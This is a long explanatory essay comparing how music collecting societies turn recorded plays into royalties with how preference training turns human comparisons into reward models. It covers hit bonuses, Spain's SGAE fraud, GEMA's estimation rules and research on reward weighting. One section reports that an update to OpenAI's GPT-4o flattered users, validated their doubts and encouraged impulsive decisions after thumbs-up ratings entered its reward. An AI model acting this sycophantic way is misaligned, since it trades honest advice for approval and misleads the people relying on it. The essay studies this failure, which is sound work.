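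Delegates are more defensible for complicated questions that don't reduce to four numbers, provided that they interview people on the actual topic and let them approve the result before it counts. A developer can also check a delegate's answers with the person it represents, which it can't do with a simulated respondent. It could pay a few hundred randomly chosen people to answer the question themselves, then compare their answers with their delegates' answers. If the delegates are less accurate for shift workers than for office workers, the developer will know whom it needs to ask directly.

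## How societies turn recorded use into payments

Each collecting society decides for itself what a play is worth, so two societies with the same complete list of radio plays could send very different cheques to the same songwriter. A developer with a full set of survey answers similarly has to decide how much each answer counts.

### From a play to a payment

For commercial radio, BMI calculates a separate rate for each song from the licence fees of the stations that played it and how often they played it, so a play on a station that pays high fees earns more than a play on one that pays low fees. For television, BMI considers how long the music lasted, how prominently the programme used it and how many people were watching. It gives different weights to theme tunes, songs performed on screen and background music. Arrangements of out-of-copyright works earn 20% of the usual rate.

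BMI then splits the money, normally half to the writers and half to their publishers. A writer without a publisher keeps both halves.

ASCAP reaches its payments through credits. HowStuffWorks gives the formula:

**credits = use weight × licensee weight × "follow the dollar" weight × time-of-day weight × general licensing allocation + premium credits**

The use weight depends on how the music was used, for example as a featured song or as background. The licensee weight reflects the station or service that played it, and the "follow the dollar" weight directs money from each medium to music played in that medium. Time of day matters mainly for television. Proxy data enter the calculation through the general licensing allocation, which adds money from places such as bars and restaurants to the payments for songs played on radio and television. Songs whose radio plays pass a threshold within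 a quarter receive premium credits.

ASCAP multiplies a song's credits by each person's share of the song, then by the value of one credit. If it had $50 million to distribute and 10 million credits to pay for, each credit would be worth $5.

The equal value per performance that ASCAP described to the Copyright Office applies only to the basic credits, because premium credits are added to them.

### What a hit bonus does

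BMI's *U.S. Radio Royalties* describes two bonuses for successful songs. BMI divides the Hit Song Bonus among songs with more than 95,000 plays in a quarter, in proportion to their plays. The Standards Bonus goes to songs with at least 2.5 million radio plays since their release, so older songs can keep earning a bonus.

BMI can vary the size of the bonus pool, so the 10% used here is only an assumption. Suppose radio brings in $1 million in a quarter and there are 10 million plays, all on stations that pay the same fees. Songs above the threshold account for 2 million of the plays. Without a bonus, every play earns ten cents. If BMI sets aside 10% of the money for songs above the threshold, every play earns nine cents and each play of those songs earns another five.

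| | Plays | No bonus | With bonus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A hit | 200,000 | $20,000 | $28,000 |
| A song exactly at the threshold | 95,000 | $9,500 | $8,550 |
| A rarely played song | 100 | $10 | $9 |

The rarely played song loses only a dollar, but the hit's extra $8,000 comes partly from thousands of songs like it. One more play would take the middle song over the threshold and earn it about $4,750, so its publisher has a strong incentive to ask radio stations for extra plays in the last week of the quarter.

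In practice, radio writers lose somewhat less than this, because part of the bonus money comes from bars and shops.

Minimum payments can also delay royalties for writers who earn little. If the rarely played song has a publisher, its writer is due $4.50. BMI would pay that by direct deposit, which has a $2 minimum, but it sends a cheque only once a writer is owed $250, or $25 in August. At $4.50 a quarter, reaching $25 would take six quarters. ASCAP's minimums are $1 by direct deposit and $100 by cheque.

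The societies defend their bonuses partly as a reflection of what successful music is worth to their customers. When BMI introduced a streaming bonus, it added that the bonus would reach songwriters who might not get one from radio. That is a fair point, but the new bonus still went to the most-streamed songs. BMI's annual bonus spreads the money more widely, because part of it is for writers with many widely streamed songs, most or all of which fell short of the quarterly bonuses.

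Bonuses also help keep successful writers from leaving. GMR, the invitation-only society founded in 2013, has between 150 and 200 members, according to BMI's *Comments of Broadcast Music, Inc* (2025), and recruits high-profile songwriters. Shane McAnally, a Nashville writer of country hits, left ASCAP for GMR. Royalty Exchange's *Nashville Hit Songwriter, Shane McAnally, Has $1.3M Dispute Over ASCAP Royalties* reports that he accused ASCAP of changing its rules to avoid paying him premiums after he gave notice. ASCAP replied that it had followed its normal policy for departing members. ASCAP also extended its premiums to popular streamed shows to encourage composers to keep their future performance royalties when they made deals with producers, according to its chief executive, quoted in MusicRow's *ASCAP Expands Royalty Premium Payment Plans* (2021).

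Small writers might also benefit from the bonus, because a society without hits would have less to sell. In the example, suppose all the hits left, taking 20% of the plays with them. If radio fees also fell by 20%, the remaining songs would earn ten cents a play, more than the nine they get with the bonus. Small writers gain from the bonus only if losing the hits would cut fees by more than 28%. That is possible, since a pop station can do without obscure songs much more easily than without hits, but a society that makes this argument should be able to estimate how much fees would fall.

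Societies do not have to pay bonuses. PRS for Music generally pays flat rates and supports new music through a separate annual donation to a foundation, so members can see what that support costs.

### One pool or a pot for each listener

Subscription streaming raises a different question, which is whether to count plays or listeners. Most services put all the subscription money into one pool and divide it by total plays. BMI's *Internet and Mobile Services* describes a similar approach, in which a song's rate depends on the service's licence fees and the number of streams. The alternative is to divide each subscriber's fee among the artists whom that subscriber played:

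**pooled payment = total fees × (the artist's plays ÷ everyone's plays)**

**per-user payment = the sum, over all subscribers, of fee × (that subscriber's plays of the artist ÷ all that subscriber's plays)**

A hypothetical service takes no cut and has two subscribers, who each pay $10 a month. One plays 900 songs, all by a rapper, and the other plays 100, all by a string quartet.

| | Plays | Fee | Their artist's income, pooled | Their artist's income, per user |
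|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Heavy listener | 900 | $10 | $18 | $10 |
| Light listener | 100 | $10 | $2 | $10 |

Under pooling, $8 of the light listener's money goes to a rapper she has never played. The argument for pooling is that every play should count equally, and the rapper supplied nine times as much listening as the quartet. But both listeners paid the same amount, and the light listener probably thought she was supporting the quartet.

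In 2021, the Centre national de la musique, a French public body, used French data from Deezer and Spotify to estimate the effect of switching from pooled to per-user division. The ten most-streamed artists would lose about 17% of their royalties, while artists outside the top 10,000 would gain about 5% on average. Royalties for rap would fall by about a fifth, and those for classical music would rise by about a quarter. Pooling does seem to cost lesser-known artists money, but only a few euros a year each at most.

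The two methods are also open to different kinds of fraud. Services commonly count a play after 30 seconds, so an account that runs nonstop can log 86,400 plays in a month. At 0.3 cents a play, a pool would pay out about $259 for a $10 subscription. Per-user division makes this pointless, because an account can never direct more than its own fee. A fraudster would do better to steal the accounts of people who rarely listen, since one play on an idle account could collect the whole fee.

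A developer that counts thumbs-up ratings from chatbot users is pooling them, and gives the most say to whoever clicks most.

### The wheel

The best-known case of people exploiting a distribution rule comes from Spain. SGAE, the country's main society for songwriters, didn't give enough weight to audience size when paying for music on television. A group of members registered large numbers of works, sometimes in the names of relatives or front men. Many were light reworkings of out-of-copyright music. Television channels then filled their early-morning hours with these works, often at barely audible volume.

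Some of the channels had a motive to play this music because they owned its publishers. A channel paid its licence fee to SGAE, which paid the writers and publishers of the night-time music, and part of the money went back to the channel. Spaniards called the arrangement *la rueda*, the wheel. Investigators put the amount involved at about €100 million between 2006 and 2011, and police arrested 18 people in 2017. According to Spanish press reports, night-time music at one point earned around 70% of SGAE's television royalties with about 1% of the audience.

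Suppose a channel broadcasts 10 minutes of music to 2 million viewers in the evening and 300 minutes to 20,000 viewers at night. If the society pays by the minute, the night-time music gets 97% of the money. If it pays by minutes multiplied by viewers, that share falls to 23%. This is still a lot for such a small audience, because a broadcaster can add minutes at four in the morning at almost no cost.

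In May 2019 CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, expelled SGAE for a year for not making the reforms CISAC wanted. SGAE limited the share of television money that night-time music could earn, its members approved new statutes in January 2020, and CISAC later readmitted it.

Other societies' rules would have made the scheme less profitable. BMI uses audience ratings for each programme, and its 20% rate for reworked old music would have removed most of the gain from registering such music. PRS for Music weights all television broadcasts by time of day. But these protections also reduce what an honest composer earns from music in a late-night arts programme, and a cap on night-time royalties hurts that composer as much as it hurts a fraud.

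### Counting how widely people play a song

GEMA, the German songwriters' society, received set lists for only a minority of live popular music events, so it had to estimate total performances from those lists. Until the late 1990s, it did this by multiplying every reported performance by the same number.

Scaling up from the lists a society receives works only if everyone is equally likely to send one in. Suppose lists arrive for one event in five, so the society multiplies by five. A well-known song that a hundred different bands each play once will appear on about 20 lists, which gives the right estimate of about 100 performances. But a band that plays its own song at a hundred concerts and sends in every list gets credit for 500 performances, 400 more than it gave.

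In 1998 GEMA introduced the PRO procedure, which made the multiplier depend on how widely people performed a work as well as how often. Works that many performers played, across the country and throughout the year, got a higher multiplier. In the example, the well-known song would keep a high multiplier and the band's own song would get a low one.

Breadth, however, is only a proxy for how completely people report. The new method corrected the overpayment of a local band that had sent in every list, but it also withheld the high multiplier from a local band that needed it because concert organisers had lost most of its lists. The main losers were singer-songwriters and bands who performed their own material, especially in one region, because nobody else was playing their songs.

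Some of them sued, but in May 2005 the Federal Court of Justice upheld the procedure. It held that GEMA could decide how to distribute the money, subject to court review for fairness, and could use estimates and generalisations where working out each writer's true share would cost too much. The complaints continued, and in 2009 more than 100,000 people signed a petition to the German parliament calling for reform of GEMA. GEMA later replaced PRO with a method that ties payments more closely to the money collected from each event.

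Small performers still depend on other people's paperwork. According to GEMA's 2022 guidance for live music, a performance counts for a given payment date only if the organiser registered the event and paid GEMA on time, and a complete set list arrived before the deadline.

The court (the Bundesgerichtshof) was less tolerant of rules aimed at suspicious individuals. In 2012 it struck down a GEMA rule that excluded set lists on which some names appeared "strikingly often" without an objective reason, and that let GEMA hold back payment while it investigated. In *Allgemeine Marktnachfrage* (2015), it rejected another rule as insufficiently transparent. That rule accounted separately for performances without "general market demand", paying a work only the net income from its own event. Both rules had an understandable purpose, since a writer can pay a friend to put on concerts of his music.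 But a songwriter who always plays her own songs will also have her name on every line of the set list, and a new work can hardly be expected to have "general market demand" already.

### Support for music with a small audience

Contemporary classical composers earn little under almost any rule that bases payments on popularity, because an orchestral piece may take a year to write and receive only two performances. German law gives them an argument for special treatment because a collecting society is supposed to support "culturally significant works and performances", as Brandhorst (2025) explains in *GEMA-Kulturförderung heute. Und morgen?*. GEMA has done this partly through a separate category for serious music, *Sparte E*, in which composers can earn extra payments through a rating procedure.

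When extra payments depend on belonging to a category, someone has to check who qualifies. The Bundesgerichtshof held in 2001 that a composer claiming these payments may have to prove that he can write commercially usable serious music and that the performances he relies on were of such music.

The recent dispute is about whether the category should exist. Its defenders can point out that concert music would earn very little without help. Its critics object that a jazz composer may put just as much work into an hour-long suite, and that other members' royalties help pay for the support. One motion from members, *Auflösung der Sparte E sowie ein spartenoffenes Förderungs- und ein einheitliches Wertungsverfahren*, would dissolve the category and open the support and the rating procedure to every kind of music.

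A rival motion, *Antrag Auflösung bzw. Neudefinition der Sparte E*, would also open support to all genres, but with a transition fund and extra money for new works of at least seven minutes. Jazz suites, long song cycles and electroacoustic pieces would all qualify. The extra money would depend on a work's length, which anyone can check, rather than on whether the work counts as serious music. The rule would probably also lead some composers to stretch pieces just past seven minutes.

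The agenda for GEMA's general assembly, *Tagesordnung 2025* (2025), had a separate section for motions on contemporary art music and the reform of cultural support. In September 2025, Brandhorst still described the new rules as plans.

### Breadth rules and small groups

Rules that reward breadth have become more common. BMI's *Satellite Radio* describes a bonus that depends partly on how many channels play a song. Since 2023, the streaming service Deezer has given double weight to artists with at least 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 different listeners. The listener minimum makes it harder for one obsessive fan or bot to earn an artist the double weight.

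Anthropic's researchers used a breadth rule in 2023, when they turned public input into a constitution. Polis, the platform they used, sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote. Its measure of consensus, slightly simplified, multiplies together the proportion of each group that agrees with a statement. Suppose there are 900 people in one group and 100 in another:

| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | All participants | Product |
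|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| B | 95% | 20% | 88% | 0.19 |
| C | 10% | 95% | 19% | 0.10 |

B wins easily in a simple count. A wins under the breadth rule, so the small group has some protection against a statement it dislikes. But C, which the small group particularly wants, comes last under both rules. If C were a request from blind users about how a chatbot should describe pictures, most of the large group might be indifferent rather than opposed. The breadth rule would treat their indifference much as GEMA's procedure treated a song that only one band played.

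An organised campaign could exploit the protection. If a few hundred people vote identically, the software may put them in their own opinion group, and they can then lower the score of any statement they reject, however popular it is with everyone else. Scattered individuals who dislike the same statement for different reasons cannot do this, because the software will have spread them across the other groups.

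A developer could instead reserve some places for requests that matter a lot to a few people, which is roughly what GEMA does for serious music. The developer would then need a way to decide which requests qualify, preferably one that people can check and that doesn't depend on who is asking.

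## How preference training turns comparisons into influence

GEMA's members can read the rules that set what a performance is worth and propose changes to them. Preference training also needs a rule for how much each person's judgement counts. That rule is part of the formula for fitting the reward model, so a developer can adopt it without discussing it.

### From comparisons to rewards

Most reward models start from the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a number, its reward *r*, and assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the difference between their rewards:

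**P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)**

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%.

Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, which has one term for every comparison:

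**loss = −Σ log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))**

A term is small if the reward model already scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and large if it scores the chosen answer below. Each comparison adds one term to the sum, whoever supplied it, so a rater's weight is the number of comparisons they supply. A rater who supplies 300 comparisons has 100 times the weight of one who supplies three.

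With only two answers, *x* and *y*, the result can be worked out by hand. Let *k* of the *n* comparisons favour *x*, and let *d* be r(x) − r(y). The loss is then −k log σ(d) − (n − k) log σ(−d). Its slope is nσ(d) − k, which is zero when σ(d) = k/n. The fitted model therefore reproduces *x*'s share of the comparisons, and the difference in reward is:

**r(x) − r(y) = log(k/(n − k))**

### A majority that loses

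Imagine 1,000 people with views on how a chatbot should handle requests to argue a political case. Answer *x* argues the case and answer *y* gives a balanced overview. An organised group of 200 people supplies three comparisons each, on different prompts. Half of the other 800 people supply one each, and the rest supply none. The group therefore makes up 20% of the population but supplies 60% of the comparisons. In the group, 80% of people prefer *x*, compared with 30% of everyone else.

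- Comparisons favouring *x*: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%
- People favouring *x*: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40%

The pooled comparisons give a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), or +0.41, whereas the population's views would give log(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. The learned difference therefore has the wrong sign. As with a skewed survey, collecting more comparisons in the same way wouldn't correct this.

The last stage of training can turn this modest difference into a near certainty. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty, scaled by a number β, for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. For two answers, the best policy under this objective multiplies the starting odds of *x* against *y* by e^(d/β). If the model started by giving each answer half the time and β is 0.1, a difference of +0.41 raises *x*'s share to 98%, and a difference of −0.41 cuts it to 2%. Kim, Zhang and colleagues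 (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that, with no penalty, even the narrowest lead produces a model that always gives the leading answer.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes, then measured how well a reward model predicted each group's choices. When the groups were equal in size, the model was right 67% of the time for one and 70% for the other. Accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49% when the other group was twice as large and to 42% when it was ten times as large, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

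### A minority with a strong view

With more than two answers, the reward model has to summarize many comparisons in one number per answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard training then ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory that measures an answer's average chance of beating the others. This happens because, much as in the two-answer case, the loss is lowest when each answer's average predicted win rate matches its average observed win rate, apart from a small correction that keeps the rewards from growing without limit. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often.

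Borda counts can favour a compromise over a majority's first choice. If 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A, then A beats both B and C 55% of the time. B beats A 45% of the time but always beats C, so its average win rate is 72.5% and it gets the highest reward. Many people would call that a good result, since nobody ranks B last.

The outcome is worse when a few people care a great deal and nearly everyone else is mildly opposed. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, using feedback from its mostly high-income customers. Most of them don't want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

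Suppose 20% of the students have low incomes. The information is worth 10 points to each of them and −1 point to each of the others, who waste time reading it. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or +1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so the learned reward difference is −1.39, and it would still be −1.39 if the information were worth 1,000 points to each low-income student.

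Real raters are less consistent than this, so their choices partly reflect how strongly they feel. If each student's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, low-income students almost always choose the information, and the others choose it 27% of the time because their preference against it is weak. The information then wins 42% of comparisons. It still loses, though by much less, and stronger preferences among low-income students would barely change the result because they already choose it almost every time.

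A better algorithm can't solve this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons may not contain enough information to rank answers by average benefit. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) note in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that comparisons also omit people's reasons and don't show whether a rater was expressing a personal taste or a view about the public good. They analysed the instructions that PRISM's 1,500 participants had written for an ideal AI model. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, but no other value did in more than a quarter. For most values, then, only a minority of people care enough to mention them.

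Letting strong feelings count for more can mean catering to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. A fanatic and a student who can't afford college may both report a preference of ten out of ten.

### Weighting people instead of comparisons

Researchers have proposed several ways to change the rule. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale wrote in 2026 that developers had not yet applied such methods to broadly available models, so the evidence comes from small experiments, often with simulated raters.

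The simplest remedy gives each person the same total weight by dividing the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons its rater supplied. In the political example, the organised group then makes up 200 of the 600 raters, *x* gets 47% of the weight and the reward difference becomes −0.13. The sign is now right, but the difference is too small because half of the other people never took part. The method guarantees only that nobody gains influence by submitting more comparisons. It is easy to apply because a developer only needs to know which comparisons came from the same person. Someone with ten accounts would still count as ten people.

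Weighting to population shares also corrects for who took part. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, write the rule as a sum over groups:

**loss = Σ (weight of group g × loss on group g's comparisons)**

Weighting the comparisons as in an oversampled survey gives the organised group a weight of 0.2/0.6, or one third, and everyone else a weight of 0.8/0.4, or 2. These weights return the reward difference to −0.41. By Kish's formula, the 1,000 weighted comparisons are only as precise as 600 equally weighted ones. As in the vaccine surveys, weighting can't correct for differences between a group's raters and its other members.

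The closest thing to a test is an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, who trained models on data with different mixes of simulated raters. When the larger group had ten raters for every one in the smaller group, the trained model's answers beat the original model's 55% of the time by the larger group's standards and 45% by the smaller group's. With equal numbers, the smaller group's figure rose to 52%, and the larger group's didn't fall (it was 56%). But the balanced data contained more raters from the smaller group, and weighting can't add raters.

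### Helping the worst-off group

Balanced data still produce one reward model, which averages tastes that may not mix. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that a single reward model leaves a gap between what a distinctive group gets and what it could get, and that the gap's lower limit rises as the group's share of the feedback falls. Their 2024 method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a separate reward model for each group instead:

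1. An algorithm assigns each rater to whichever reward model best predicts that rater's choices.
2. It retrains each reward model on the raters assigned to it, then repeats both steps until the groups settle.
3. During reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the AI system to raise that group's reward, over and over.

The researchers first tried this with film reviews, where 80% of the preference data favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long, while the new method produced reviews that were positive and short. In the larger test with simulated raters, the new method's answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% of the time by the other's, which was better than ordinary training did on balanced data.

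A review can easily be short and positive, but a chatbot can't both argue a political case and decline to argue it. In a direct conflict like that, the method's choice can depend on an arbitrary technical decision about where to set the zero point for each group's rewards. Finding the worst-off group means comparing the *levels* of different groups' rewards, but Bradley–Terry rewards have meaning only as differences, so adding 5 to all of a group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices. In the political example, *x* is better than *y* by 1.39 for the organised group and worse by 0.85 for everyone else. If both groups' reward for *y* is set to zero, everyone else is the worse-off group whenever the chatbot gives *x*, so the rule always chooses *y*. If the reward for *x* is set to zero instead, the rule always chooses *x*. (Both results ignore the penalty for moving away from the starting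 model.)

The method also works poorly for the smallest groups, which need it most. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review test with smaller minorities and found that a minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, so a small group's model is inaccurate, and the system is then trained to satisfy a poor estimate of what the group's members want. The paper's alternative learns traits that all groups share from everyone's comparisons, and uses each group's own data only to determine how much each trait matters to that group. This improved win rates by up to 20%.

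Training several reward models is also expensive, and *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable.

### Answers in proportion to their support

Kim and colleagues take a different approach, in which the model gives each answer roughly as often as people rank it first. Comparisons don't reveal first choices directly, but they do limit them. Everyone whose favourite is A will choose A over any rival, so the share of such people can't be larger than A's lowest win rate against a single rival. The method calculates this lowest win rate, *u*, for every answer:

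**chance of giving an answer = its u ÷ the sum of every answer's u**

In a population where 50% rank the answers A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, A, C and the remaining 20% rank them C, A, B, the results are:

| Answer | People who rank it first | Lowest win rate | Chance of being given |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 50% | 70% | 58% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 17% |

Ordinary training with no penalty would always give A. This method guarantees each answer a chance of at least its share of first choices divided by the sum of the lowest win rates. That sum is 1.2, so every group gets at least 83% of its proportional share. The method also limits what a group can gain by lying. In this example, C's supporters could not raise its chance above 20%, whatever they reported. The general guarantee is weaker, and in the worst case a group of 20% could raise its answer's chance to 60%.

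The researchers tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Ordinary training always recommended the same film, which beat a randomly chosen one 78% of the time but left supporters of the others with nothing. The proportional method's recommendations won only 60% of the time, but every film got at least 49% of its proportional share.

Results for language models were weaker. In a test with made-up questions about favourite colours, the worst-served colour got 9% of its share. The win rate against the original model was 62%, compared with 86% for a standard method. In two tests with GPT-4.1 as the rater, the worst-served group's share rose from 38% to 50% on style but only from 13% to 14% on expertise. The method needs about as much computing as ordinary training with a reward model. Kim and colleagues say that measuring proportionality in a language model's answers is an open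 problem.

Proportionality also means less here than in a parliament. A user whose favourite is C gets it 17% of the time, at random, and people who dislike C sometimes get it too. This may be harmless for style, but it is an odd way to decide whether a chatbot should refuse a request. Where a choice affects only the user, letting users choose a setting would match answers to people much better.

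The method also treats the comparisons as if they came from a representative population. In the political example, 60% of the comparisons favor *x* but only 40% of people do, so the method would give *x* 60% of the time. A developer would first have to weight the data to match population shares.

### Too many copies of one answer

A Borda count depends on which answers are in the pool, so adding near-copies of one answer can change the ranking of the others. If *x* beats *y* 40% of the time and *z* 75% of the time, its average win rate is 57.5%. If *y* beats both *x* and *z* 60% of the time, its average is 60% and it ranks first. Adding a second answer almost identical to *z* raises the average for *x* to 63%, because *x* usually beats that answer too. The average for *y* stays at 60%, so *y* drops to second place even though nobody's opinion has changed.

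Members of SGAE profited by registering light reworkings of old tunes, and someone who could add answers to a training set might similarly try adding light rewordings of existing ones. Near-copies probably arise more often by accident, because language models write most of the answers and often write nearly the same thing.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that standard training is vulnerable to this problem and proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. In the example, *z* and its copy would each count about half, which puts *y* back in first place. They proved that under their method, adding a near-copy can't change the rewards much if raters value similar answers similarly and the comparisons are representative. In a small case study with AI-written answers to one prompt and AI raters, near-copies shifted the rewards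 from standard training significantly more than those from the new method. The extra work is in measuring how similar the answers are.

Reducing the weight of common answers doesn't supply missing ones. Zhang and colleagues tried four standard ways of steering a model towards particular values. All four struggled with answers from PRISM, which came from 21 models, but worked much better with answers from a single model prompted for diverse values. A developer worried about minorities might therefore gain more by improving the prompt used to generate answers than by changing how people's preferences are counted.

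### Who draws the groups

Some of these remedies need labels showing which group each rater belongs to, and others create groups in less obvious ways.

| Method | What the developer needs to know | Who or what forms the groups |
|---|---|---|
| One weight per person | Which comparisons came from the same rater | No groups |
| Population shares | Each rater's group, and the group's true size | The developer, often using census categories |
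| Worst-off group | Which comparisons came from the same rater | An algorithm, after the developer sets the number of groups |
| Proportional answers | Only the comparisons | The list of answers, since people with the same favourite form a group |
| Less weight for near-copies | How similar the answers are | No groups of people, but the developer's measure groups the answers |

Working without group labels is useful because forms omit many groups that matter. But somebody still makes the choices that labels would have made visible. If a developer tells the algorithm to find two groups, it will put members of a third into whichever of the two fits them less badly. The proportional method can't represent a group whose preferred answer isn't on the list.

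Similarity measures can also hide disagreement. Two replies to a bereaved user might be identical except for one sentence about faith. Software that compares wording could treat them as near-copies, even though some users would care more about that sentence than about all the rest.

Organised groups can also exploit automatic grouping, as they can on Polis. If 50 campaigners rate identically, they may get their own reward model, and the worst-off rule will then steer training towards their preferences.

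### Raters who exaggerate

All of this assumes that raters answer honestly. In the earlier example, where B won as a compromise, the 55% who prefer A could pretend to like B least. B's average win rate would fall from 72.5% to 45%, and A would win. This requires coordination and some knowledge of the rival answers, which an organised group is more likely to have than scattered raters.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods designed for diverse preferences are also open to manipulation. In one example, one rater cares only about brevity and another only about warmth (labels added). The system chooses the answer with the higher total value.

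| | Answer A: brevity 0.5, warmth 0.5 | Answer B: brevity 0.75, warmth 0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Value to the brevity rater | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to the warmth rater | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Total if both are honest** | **1.0** | **0.75** |
| Brevity rater pretends to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Total after the pretence** | **0.5** | **0.75** |

The brevity rater gets B by consistently choosing colder answers, gaining 0.25 while the warmth rater loses 0.5. A similar pretence works against MaxMin-RLHF, because a rater who claims to be badly off gets more weight. In an extreme case, one rater can make the result almost worthless for everyone else by pretending to care strongly about a feature that no other rater cares about.

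A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever do better by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with *k* raters, any such method will in some situations achieve no more than 1/*k* of the best possible total benefit. The proof relies on a classic theorem about voting, which implies that with three or more possible outcomes, a deterministic strategyproof rule has to follow one fixed voter. That voter has no reason to lie, but the result might be very bad for everyone else. This is a worst case, and most real disagreements would be milder.

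They therefore propose an approximately strategyproof compromise. The method estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, with a margin of error. For each feature it takes the median across raters, then chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimates within those margins. A median resists exaggeration because a rater who is above it can't raise it by claiming to be further above.

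The case for the method is theoretical. It assumes that an answer's value is a weighted sum of known features and that a model can vary each feature independently, although warmer answers are usually longer. With *k* raters, *d* features and *n* comparisons from each rater, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). But the upper limit on the total benefit lost includes a term proportional to k√(d/n), which grows with the number of raters. For 1,000 raters and ten features, ignoring the formula's unspecified constants, each rater would have to supply more than ten million comparisons before that limit became useful, and nobody could collect that much data. The method may still do better in practice than its guarantee.

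Medians also don't reflect how strongly a minority needs something. If 20% of raters badly need detailed descriptions of pictures and 80% don't care either way, the median value of detail is zero, so blind users lose out, as they did under the breadth rule. Separate evidence, such as tests with blind users, would help a developer tell a real need from an exaggerated one.

### Thumbs-up as a training signal

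Developers can also train on ratings from ordinary users, who far outnumber paid raters. OpenAI tried this in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. The ratings probably contributed to the flattery, but OpenAI did not isolate their effect.

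User ratings can be a useful signal, but with enough weight they can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the main signal scores the flattering answer 0.4 below the honest one, while users' ratings score it 0.8 above. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward and the main signal makes up the rest, the honest answer scores higher by 0.16. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.08. The two answers tie when the ratings make up one third, and a developer that raised their weight gradually might see nothing wrong until it passed that point.

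More representative ratings would not necessarily have prevented the problem. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went with the users' response and later said this was the wrong decision. Its release process did not test for flattery. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may give a thumbs-up to bad advice about leaving a job and regret it only months later, when they can no longer rate it.

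User ratings seem much safer as a way to find bad answers for staff to examine than as a reward for the model to maximise. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback was one of the signals that helped it notice GPT-4o's sycophancy within days. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky, but that may go too far.

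## Unclaimed royalties and missing answers

None of these training methods can account for people who supplied no comparisons, and leaving them out can seem neutral. Collecting societies find missing information harder to ignore, because it leaves them holding money that belongs to somebody.

The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) publishes detailed figures on this. The US Congress provided for it in the Music Modernization Act of 2018, and since January 2021 it has run a blanket licence that lets streaming services copy songs, a right separate from the performance right that ASCAP and BMI license. According to the MLC's *2025 Annual Royalty Recap*, it was still holding about $614.9 million as of its February 2026 distribution:

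| Category | Amount | Share of all royalties processed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unmatched | $328.2 million | 7.8% |
| Unclaimed | $260.5 million | 6.2% |
| On hold | $26.2 million | 0.6% |

Suppose two friends write a song and put a recording of it online. The streaming services report every play to the MLC, but if neither friend has registered the song, the MLC can't tell whose it is and the royalties are unmatched. If one registers it and claims half, the MLC can pay that half, while the other half is unclaimed. If both claim 60%, their claims total 120%, and the MLC puts money on hold until the friends sort it out. Lawsuits and checks on payees can also lead to a hold.

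The MLC often quotes its match rate of nearly 92%. But a song counts as matched even if part of it is unclaimed, so 14.6% of royalties are still unpaid, not 8%.

### Finding owners later

The MLC keeps matching old usage data against new registrations. For 2025, this raised the average match rate from 85% at the first attempt to 90%. For 2021 to 2024, it has produced about $205 million in extra payments.

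The MLC also received about $397 million from 21 streaming services that had failed to find the owners of songs played between 2007 and 2020. The MLC's *Looking One Year Ahead* reports that it has since matched nearly 80% of this money and paid out nearly 58%. Many of the owners could therefore be found with more work.

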